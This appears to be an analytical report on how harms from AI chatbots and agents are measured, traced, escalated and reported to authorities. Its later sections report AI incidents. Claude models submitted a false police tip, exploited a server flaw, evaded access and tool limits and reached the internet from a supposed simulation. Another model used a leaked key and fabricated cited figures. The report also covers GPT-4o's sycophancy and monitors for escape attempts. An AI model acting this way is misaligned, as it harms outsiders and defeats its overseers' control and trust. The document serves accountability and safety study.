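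Surveying the same people twice gives some evidence of whether the AI use or the harm came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the chatbot service Character.AI and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. But a divorce or a lost job between the two surveys could increase both chatbot use and unhappiness. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, about a year after the first, and the researchers had to correct statistically for the dropouts.

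In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and other researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing a form of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

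After adjusting for time spent chatting, the researchers found that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who used text. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. Participants who spent more time chatting each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot.

Only some of these results support a causal claim. The study assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may be a result of loneliness. The adjustment for time also weakens the comparison between voice and text, because adjusting for something the treatment has changed can undo the balance that randomisation created. Time did depend on the condition, with text users averaging 4.4 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice 6.2. Finally, everyone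 in the study used a chatbot, so there is no group without one to compare them with. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the change of season could account for this.

A more recent trial compared people who kept using AI with people who stopped. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for violations.

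Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the study ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also met more people in person, but their working hours, emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly. The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had held their accounts longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used AI.

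Several features of the trial could have distorted such a small effect. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who complied earned a bonus of $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this difference and got similar estimates. Nearly a fifth of the two-week participants who finished had broken the rules at least once, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

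The trial also does not test AI friendship, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI, so the loss of small everyday exchanges may explain the result. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that did test companionship, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The researchers found no overall effect on loneliness, but a trial that small could easily miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The experiments support a small effect of everyday AI use on loneliness, but they don't show whether AI friends made Gallup's respondents lonelier.

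Like other field studies, trials can easily miss rare harms. If 10 in 100,000 families have a child poisoned by painkillers and a chatbot doubles that rate, researchers would need about 235,000 families in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Researchers also cannot ethically give parents dangerous advice on purpose.

Even a perfect trial measures only the net effect. Suppose there are 10 poisonings per 100,000 families without the chatbot and 15 with it. The chatbot may have caused five poisonings and prevented none, or caused ten and prevented five by giving correct doses to parents who would otherwise have guessed. The chatbot is responsible for a third of the 15 cases in the first situation and two-thirds in the second. The trial would give the same result in both, and it cannot show which children the chatbot harmed.

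### Phased releases, outages and model updates

When a provider releases a product in one region before another, researchers can compare the two. In this invented example, the chatbot becomes available in the north but not yet in the south:

| Poisonings per 100,000 families | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (has the chatbot) | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| South (does not have it yet) | 18 | 24 | +6 |

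The estimated effect is 12 − 6 = 6 extra poisonings per 100,000 families. Statisticians call this calculation difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of a flu season that hits both regions equally, as well as permanent differences between the regions, such as the north's higher starting rate.

The calculation assumes that the north's figure would also have risen by six without the chatbot. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether the regions' figures rose and fell together in earlier months. They can also check an outcome the chatbot should not affect, such as the number of children who swallow batteries. If that number also rose sharply in the north, something else probably changed there. The comparison fails if the stronger syrup reached northern shops in the same month, or if the provider chose the north because it expected trouble in the south. A provider could avoid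 the second problem by drawing lots among many regions, which would turn the release into a randomised trial.

An outage takes the chatbot away from everybody, usually for reasons unrelated to children's health. Researchers can compare the number of poisonings during the outage with the number during the same hours in other weeks. This works only for harms that follow quickly, so it might detect wrong doses but not loneliness. Outages are also short, so a low count may be due to chance. If there are normally two poisonings in six hours, there would be none about one time in seven by chance alone. The effect will look smaller than it is if parents switch to another company's chatbot.

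A model update changes the product at a known time, so investigators can compare the last days of the old version with the first days of the new one. This can show that the update increased harm, but not whether parents would be better off with no chatbot. Edits to instructions or filters around the same time can make it hard to tell which change was responsible. If the old version is safe enough to leave running, keeping a random sample of accounts on it for a few weeks would remove much of the ambiguity.

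### Reconstructing a single case

Doctors, courts and families usually want to know about one child rather than an average. An investigator then has to establish what caused the output and whether the output caused the harm. Answering these questions depends on records saved at the time.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including standing instructions and uploaded files | What information the model received | Provider and deployer |
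| Outputs, with exact times | What the system recommended, and whether it did so before the harmful act | Provider, sometimes the user |
| Tool actions and their results | What an agent did outside the conversation | Deployer and the owners of the tools |
| Model version and settings | Which system to test again | Provider |
| Permissions, with dates of changes | What the agent was able and allowed to do | Deployer |
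| Approvals | Who accepted an action, and what that person saw | Deployer |

Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping organisational records, including records of design changes after release, safeguards and the procedure for escalating concerns. These records can show, for example, that a clinic switched off a dose check to save time.

Investigators can use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the harm and works backwards through the failures that could have combined to produce it. Sidhu and colleagues describe a project that used language models to suggest candidate causes from incident reports. Such suggestions are only hypotheses until someone checks them against the records. Another framework they describe, for AI agents, divides the possible causes into three groups:

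- System factors, such as flaws in the training data.
- Contextual factors, such as access to a particular tool or a hidden instruction in a web page.
- Cognitive errors, such as misreading the user's request.

An investigator can test a suspected cause of the output by rerunning the prompt on the same model version and changing only that element. If the chatbot names the wrong dose in 30 of 100 runs with the clinic's instructions and in none without them, the instructions are the likely cause. One run of each would not be enough, because replies vary by chance. The test is impossible if the provider has deleted that model version.

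To find out what the parent would have done with a different answer, the investigator needs evidence from outside the system, because rerunning the model cannot show this. A syringe marked at the dose the chatbot named, or a text message from the parent quoting its answer, would strengthen the case that the answer led to the dose. The case would be much weaker if the parent had given the same dose the previous evening, before opening the chatbot.

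### Where the trail breaks

Usually, no single organisation holds all this evidence. If a parent asks a clinic's chatbot about a child's medicine, and the chatbot runs on another company's model, the model provider has the prompt and the reply but may not know who the patient is. The clinic knows the patient but may not know that the provider has changed the model. Only the parent knows how much medicine the child swallowed. The provider's log also doesn't show what happens to an answer after someone copies it into a message or reads it aloud.

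Organisations may be unable to help trace a harm even if they want to. Rao and colleagues cite privacy commitments to business customers as one obstacle to sharing logs, in addition to the legal limits on sharing personal data. An employer may have no record if staff use unapproved tools. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems of current AI agents may not keep enough detail for an investigation. They reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered tracing outputs downstream.

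NVIDIA's method is a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect in an output. In a common design for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words. A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, so it almost certainly came from the watermarked model. The phrase "give 10 ml" is far too short for such a test. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that users who want to hide a text's origin can easily remove its watermark.

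An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's actions that shows the recipient which agent is acting, and perhaps who runs it. A pharmacy that received a dangerous order with such a label could contact the right clinic within minutes. Criminals can omit or forge the label unless the recipient's software requires proof of the agent's identity. A watermark can connect a text to a model, and an identifier can connect an action to an agent, but an investigator still has to show that the harm would not have happened anyway.

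### Causation in the lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight US states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main allegation is that the company described ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. The attorneys general allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent.

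Different allegations against ChatGPT call for different comparisons. To show that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide, a plaintiff would have to argue that the person would have lived if the conversation had not happened. If the claim is that ChatGPT failed to discourage the suicide, the plaintiff would have to compare its reply with a better one, such as one that persuaded the user to call a helpline. Dependency on ChatGPT develops over months, so an experiment in which some people stop using it would be better evidence than any single chat.

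Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also say the harms were foreseeable. Foreseeability matters to whether OpenAI should have acted, but a company can foresee a risk that played no part in a particular death. The states may not need to prove every injury, because consumer-protection laws often let an attorney general win by showing that a company misled its customers. The plaintiffs in four private lawsuits filed the same day allege that OpenAI's products harmed specific people, so they will find it harder to avoid the question of whether the harm would have happened without those products.

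OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections do not work as intended. A claim about a past injury depends on the model in use at the time, but the case for changing the product rests on how it behaves now.

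Causation is easier to establish for another allegation, that OpenAI's agents committed computer crimes. The states cite the company's admissions about an agent that hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. When an agent does the damage itself, no user's decision comes between the output and the harm, and the logs may be enough to show what happened.

### How much evidence to require before acting

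Official bodies disagree about how much causal evidence to request in incident reports, and when. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form first requests a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive causes to a final report. The OECD proposes asking from the outset whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether overreliance, misuse or human error was involved. Sidhu and colleagues favour asking only for suspected causes at first, with each answer marked as known, estimated or unknown. Early reports would then be quicker to write but less useful for comparing causes across incidents.

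The argument for a high standard of proof is that acting on the wrong cause can do harm. If the stronger syrup caused the poisonings, shutting down the chatbot leaves children in danger and takes correct advice away from other parents. The argument against it is that good evidence takes time to gather, and much of it belongs to the company under suspicion. Zhao and colleagues finished their main study period in early July 2026 and published in November. A company also has a reason to keep poor records if outsiders must prove causation before anyone acts.

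Some of the disagreement arises because courts and regulators ask different questions. A civil court commonly asks whether a product more likely than not caused a particular person's injury. If R is the risk with the product divided by the risk without it, and the product never prevents the injury, then

**share of injuries due to the product = (R − 1) / R**

A product causes more than half of the injuries among its users only if it more than doubles their risk. If a chatbot raises the risk of some injury by 20%, it causes one in six of the injuries among its users (0.2 / 1.2). An injured user could not win a lawsuit on that statistic alone. But if 6,000 users were injured, the chatbot would have caused 1,000 of those injuries, and a regulator could reasonably want to prevent them.

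Stronger evidence of harm does not settle what to do about it. Common Sense Media urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product, without waiting for a trial to show how much harm the chatbot causes. Zhao and colleagues have experimental evidence that giving up AI reduces loneliness, but they consider giving it up completely impractical and probably undesirable because AI assistants are also useful. They recommend designing assistants that encourage people to spend time with each other.

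## How findings reach people who can act

A company usually has to decide what to do about an alarm before anyone knows its cause. Suppose the cumulative sum of dangerous-dose reports about the medical chatbot passes its threshold on a Monday morning. In a well-organised company, the alarm would then lead to seven steps:

1. An analyst carries out triage, a quick first sorting. The analyst rules out errors in the data, reads a sample of the reports, and either dismisses the alarm or passes it on.
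2. The analyst rates the severity of the case by how bad the harm could be, how many people use the feature and how fast the count is rising. The rating sets the deadline for a decision, such as four hours if a child could die and two weeks for a confusing answer about vitamins.
3. One named person becomes the owner of the case until it closes, with a deputy for nights and holidays.
4. The owner takes the evidence to somebody with the power to change the product, who makes a decision and writes down the reasons.
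5. Engineers carry out the decision, for example by stopping the chatbot from naming doses for children under 12.
6. The team checks whether the action worked.
7. The team adds the failures to the tests that the next model must pass, and adjusts the output filter.

The severity rating should reflect potential harm as well as confirmed harm. The team needs more than one indicator to check whether its action worked, because the share of dangerous answers will drop the day the chatbot stops naming doses, even if parents respond by guessing the dose. Only the poison centre's figures can show whether children are safer. When the team revises its tests, it should keep some of the failed conversations out of training so that the tests stay fair.

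OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, adopted in September 2026, describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, meaning cases in which a model does something its users or developers did not intend. According to 澎湃新闻's *OpenAI调整安全问题披露机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the framework, any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams. The company then classes it as ready to disclose or as needing a small or large investigation. A case can qualify before it has caused harm, and OpenAI can publish it before finding a complete remedy.

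In one of the first six reports, a model had to answer a routine question about a Californian county's revenue. It found an exposed access key in a public code repository and used it without permission. When it still could not get the data, it made up figures and attributed them to the source the user had specified. OpenAI's three classes describe how much work remains before publication, so a team would still need a severity rating to know how quickly to stop such behaviour.

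### Actions and their costs

Withdrawing a model is the most drastic response to an alarm, and companies have many milder ones.

| Action | Main cost | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Little money, but people stop reading frequent warnings | Yes |
| Edit the system prompt | Possible side effects on unrelated answers | Yes, often within hours |
| Tighten an output filter | More refusals of harmless requests | Yes |
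| Restrict a feature or a group of users | Loss of useful answers | Yes |
| Ban an account | Harm to users banned by mistake; the person may open another account | Usually, on appeal |
| Return to an earlier model | Loss of improvements; return of old faults | Yes, if both versions still exist |
| Notify the police | Loss of privacy; danger to people wrongly suspected | No |
| Withdraw the model | Loss of all its benefits; failure of products built on it | Yes, but customers may have left |

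A deployer can take some of these steps itself. For example, a clinic can switch off its chatbot without waiting for the provider. The provider of an open-weight model has fewer options, because it can publish a warning or a corrected version but cannot make anyone install the new version. The team can also choose to keep watching, which takes no extra work, but any injuries that happen while it gathers evidence cannot be undone.

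### When to act before the evidence is complete

A simple rule compares the expected harm from waiting with the cost of acting:

**Act now if p × H > C**

Here p is the probability that the signal is real, meaning that the chatbot is causing the extra harm. H is the harm the company avoids by not waiting for more evidence, and C is the cost of acting. If H is $10 million and C is $1 million, the company should act when p exceeds 0.1. A manager who waits until the chatbot is more likely than not to be at fault is using a threshold of 0.5, which is five times as high.

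Both H and C depend on how long the investigation takes. Suppose the harm amounts to $1 million a day, restricting the chatbot costs $100,000 a day and the investigation takes ten days. That gives the figures above. A 20-day investigation would double both H and C, so the threshold would stay at 0.1. But if the harm grows by 20% a day, ten days of waiting would cause about $26 million in harm, and the threshold would fall below 0.04. A company therefore often has to act on weaker evidence when a risk is volatile.

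The company can also compare several actions by calculating p × H − C for each. In this invented example, a warning prevents a little of the harm, and a complete withdrawal also prevents errors on other medical topics:

| Action | Cost | Harm avoided if the signal is real | Net benefit at p = 0.06 | Net benefit at p = 0.3 | Net benefit at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn parents | $50,000 | $1 million | $10,000 | $250,000 | $950,000 |
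| Stop naming doses | $1 million | $10 million | −$400,000 | $2 million | $9 million |
| Withdraw the chatbot | $5 million | $11 million | −$4.3 million | −$1.7 million | $6 million |

If there is a 6% chance that the signal is real, only the warning is worthwhile. At 30%, the company should stop the chatbot from naming doses. It should not withdraw the chatbot even if the signal is certain to be real, because the restriction on naming doses prevents nearly as much harm at a fifth of the cost.

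The rule depends on p and H, and both are hard to estimate. The share of past alarms that turned out to be real gives a starting point for p, but a new kind of failure has no past alarms to count. Estimating H requires putting a price on injuries. For a possible catastrophe, H is so large that a company following the rule would act on almost any suspicion, and its decision would depend on a tiny probability that nobody can measure. A company that acts whenever p reaches 0.1 will be wrong in up to nine cases out of ten. If users start ignoring its warnings as a result, the next warning will prevent less harm.

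### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An organisation can fail to detect a problem, or detect it and make the wrong decision. OpenAI did both with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, to the point of validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger or urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional training signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

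Before OpenAI launched the update, results generally looked good in the automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. That was a failure of detection, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it, a decision the company later called wrong.

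The decision is understandable, though harder to defend. The testers had not named sycophancy, so managers were weighing a vague doubt against several favourable numbers. But a vague doubt can be reason enough to wait when waiting does little harm. Delaying a routine update for a week to investigate would probably have been such a case, whereas a flawed update could reach ChatGPT's whole audience, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put at 500 million people a week.

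OpenAI responded quickly after the launch. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday, the problem was clear. Staff edited the system prompt late that night as a quick, partial fix while they prepared to fully restore the previous model. They began restoring it on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This monitoring measured how the model behaved and how users reacted to it. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice during those days. The company did promise to add checks for sycophancy to its tests and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

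### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that human reviewers had examined the account and the company had banned it, but had not contacted the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

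OpenAI detected the attacker's conversations the first time, and the dispute is about how it responded. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leadership decided against it. The attacker later opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed. The company discovered that account only after the attacker's name became public.

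People who were at the school filed 30 lawsuits against OpenAI in September 2026. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that the company's public-relations team overruled its safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this. He says that the investigators report to him, that the head of the public-relations team played no part in the original decision, and that public-relations concerns did not influence it. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for failing to warn the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

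OpenAI has since changed its criteria for reporting users to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company now recognises that a user may pose an imminent danger without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account that it banned in June 2025, so the original decision not to report it was wrong by the company's current standard. A report might still not have prevented the attack, because the police might have found no grounds to intervene.

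OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure as of April. Classifiers, blocklists and other automated tools flag an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer examines it in context. The reviewer can dismiss it, treat it as a violation or ask for a more detailed review. A small number of cases go to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

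OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that there was no baseline. To judge the new criteria, outsiders would need to know how many cases the investigators considered, how many referrals the police found justified and how many violent users the company missed. OpenAI plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027.

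Such figures are also needed for mistaken reports, because looser criteria expose more innocent people to police attention over a violent story or an angry remark. OpenAI is also limiting the detail ChatGPT gives all users about past mass attacks, and plans to make its answers more cautious when someone's recent chats contain warning signs of violence.

### Claude's actions on real websites

Downstream results can also come from a company's own tests. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description"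 near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and making destructive submissions, but they did not forbid the model to submit forms in general. A monitor that checked only for violations of these rules could therefore have missed the tip.

The false homicide tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police was marked as spam and never reached an investigator, which makes it a near miss. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip. The police said it was unacceptable that detecting and reporting the tip took more than two months, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them saying that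 such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

The date when Anthropic's staff found the tip determines how much of this was a failure of detection. The company needs better monitors if they didn't find it until October, but if they already knew in August, it needs a faster way to decide whom to tell.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact, and it notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also imposed a broad but easily reversed restriction, turning off live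 internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

Haiku 4.5 had already been released, but a model can also affect outsiders before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

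Anthropic did not find that case until August. A July search of about 141,000 transcripts, done with help from an AI agent, had found three such incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

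Anthropic has also moved some checks from later searches to the time when the model acts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This makes the response almost immediate, but only for behaviour the classifier recognises. It might not have stopped the police tip, because that test deliberately gave the model internet access.

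### Fixed triggers and case-by-case judgement

A trigger is a level of an indicator, fixed in advance, at which a named person must make a decision. For the medical chatbot, it could be three confirmed dangerous doses for children in one day. The main argument for triggers is that people set them before they know which launch or customer will be at stake. That makes it harder to explain away a bad result, and outsiders can check whether the company followed its own rule. Triggers also save time, because nobody has to debate whether a problem deserves a meeting.

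The argument for using judgement rather than fixed triggers is that nobody can set a trigger for a problem they haven't thought of. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so no sycophancy score could have stopped the GPT-4o update. Fixed trigger levels also go out of date as use changes, and people can game them. A person can consider context that an indicator omits, such as a flu season.

OpenAI's two cases suggest that a trigger does not have to be a number from a classifier. Its expert testers were right to doubt GPT-4o, and some reviewers reportedly wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account. In both cases, the judgement of people close to the evidence was a better guide than the favourable metrics or the formal threshold. However, these cases were chosen because they went wrong, and there may be many others in which staff raised doubts that proved unfounded. A company could require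 a second review by someone outside the product team whenever an expert tester has an unexplained doubt, or whenever two reviewers recommend calling the police.

A trigger can also leave room for judgement by setting a default. After three confirmed dangerous doses, for example, the chatbot could stop naming doses within four hours unless the medical director gives a written reason to continue. The default protects children even if the alarm comes on a Saturday night and nobody answers the phone. Such defaults suit actions that are easy to reverse. Notifying the police is not easy to reverse, so a person should make that decision each time.

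### How the human link fails

Too many alarms can overwhelm the people who review them. The classifier in the earlier example produced about 101,000 flags from 100 million conversations. If those conversations were one day's traffic, reading every flagged one at five minutes each would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. With fewer staff, each case gets less attention or waits longer. Reviewers who have just dismissed 99 false alarms may also read the next case less carefully, which is known as alarm fatigue. A company can reduce the load by merging duplicates and ranking cases by severity. It could also check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting test cases, like the fake approval requests suggested earlier for agents.

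Ranking creates a risk that people will trust the automated rating too much. If software rates a dangerous conversation as low risk, the conversation may sit at the bottom of the queue until the company deletes it. Reviewers can check a random sample of low-rated cases to catch such mistakes, but a small sample can't rule out many more. If they check 3,000 cases out of a million and find nothing serious, then by the rule of three there could still be about 1,000 serious cases in the million. Anthropic's first search for security incidents shows a related danger, since a clean result is no evidence about transcripts that the software never examined.

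Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. Kandikatla and Radeljić argue in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) that overseers need enough authority and independence to challenge an AI system's outputs. They distinguish a human in the loop, who takes part in the system's decisions as they happen, from a human on the loop, who supervises and intervenes when something goes wrong. A monitoring team that can only write reports fills neither role. If it is also blamed when a product hurts someone, it becomes what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", held responsible for a system it did not control.

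A company could give monitors authority without giving them control of the company by granting them more power over actions that are easier to reverse. An engineer on night duty could restrict a feature for 24 hours without permission, but lifting the restriction would require a second person. Only senior management could withdraw a model.

Senior managers, however, face commercial pressure, because the company pays most of the cost of acting while users and strangers suffer most of the harm from waiting. If a company expects to bear a share s of the harm, through compensation and lost customers, its private threshold for p is C / (s × H). With H at $10 million and C at $1 million, as in the earlier example, a company that bears half of the harm will act when p exceeds 0.2. A company that bears only 5% will not act even when it is certain of the harm, because it would spend $1 million to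 save $500,000.

Lawsuits raise that share. Bond reports that before the September filings over Tumbler Ridge, NPR had counted more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms to people. But litigation comes long after the decision. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the problem is letting companies that profit from AI oversee their own safety systems.

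### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies try to limit these pressures by separating the people who take risks from those who check them. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposes that AI companies adopt the same model:

- The first line consists of the research and product teams, which build the systems and manage the risks they create.
- The second line includes specialists in risk, law and compliance, who support the first line but also monitor and challenge it.
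- The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board of directors.

In the medical chatbot case, the product team would handle Monday's alarm and restrict the answers about doses. The risk team would check the severity rating and could object to a decision to do nothing. Months later, auditors would examine a sample of closed cases, including dismissed alarms, and tell the board if the product team had repeatedly rated dangerous answers as minor. This would give a reviewer whose warning management had rejected some chance of an independent hearing.

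The model is common outside AI. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew of the model said their organisation used it. In 2023, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the medium-sized AI laboratories had adopted it, though the big technology companies did have internal auditors.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and its popularity is not evidence that it does. The evidence for internal audit on its own is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, the sample was small and the survey measured only what managers believed. Randomised trials of a company's whole structure are impractical, and firms apply the model too differently to compare easily.

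Critics have also identified several ways this separation can fail. Product teams often have stronger incentives to make money than to reduce risk. The second line may lack independence from them, lack the expertise to challenge them, or see only the information they choose to share. When several groups are responsible, each may assume that another has dealt with the problem. Direct access to raw logs and complaints would make the second line less dependent on product teams for information, but it would still need people who can interpret them.

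Extra layers also take time, which matters most for volatile risks. If the second line has to approve every restriction, a dangerous answer stays available while the product and risk teams discuss it. The product team could instead restrict the feature at once and let the risk team review the decision afterwards. It would need approval in advance only to lift the restriction or to take an irreversible action. Internal audit is too slow to stop a harm that spreads in days, but it can discover that a company keeps dismissing the same kind of warning. Some proposals for banks add a fourth line of external auditors and public supervisors, so that reports of such problems can go beyond the board.

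## How findings reach public authorities

Whether a company must tell a public authority that its AI system hurt someone depends mainly on how the law defines an incident. These definitions differ so much that a company might have to report the poisoning of one child in the EU but not the poisoning of a hundred children in California.

### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California introduced a requirement that September with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois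 has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect along with New York's at the beginning of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Little effect before December 2027 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
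| What counts | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office | A national market surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
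| Recipient's powers | Evaluate the model, restrict its sale, impose fines | Order corrections or a withdrawal | Review and forward reports | Review and forward reports, write further rules |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Under both EU articles, a serious incident must directly or indirectly lead to actual harm, so near misses do not count. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the harms that qualify: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have complained that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

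Article 55 sets no fixed deadline for reporting incidents, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Providers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, promise a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates until they have resolved the incident.

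Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. According to the practitioners' guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 72 requires the same providers to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout the systems' lifetimes, including data from deployers. Of all these provisions, Article 72 comes closest to legally requiring third-stage monitoring.

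For now, Articles 72 and 73 have little practical effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. A chatbot that counts as a medical device would therefore not be subject to these duties until 2028, although the EU's older medical device rules have their own incident reporting requirements. The amendment did not postpone Article 55.

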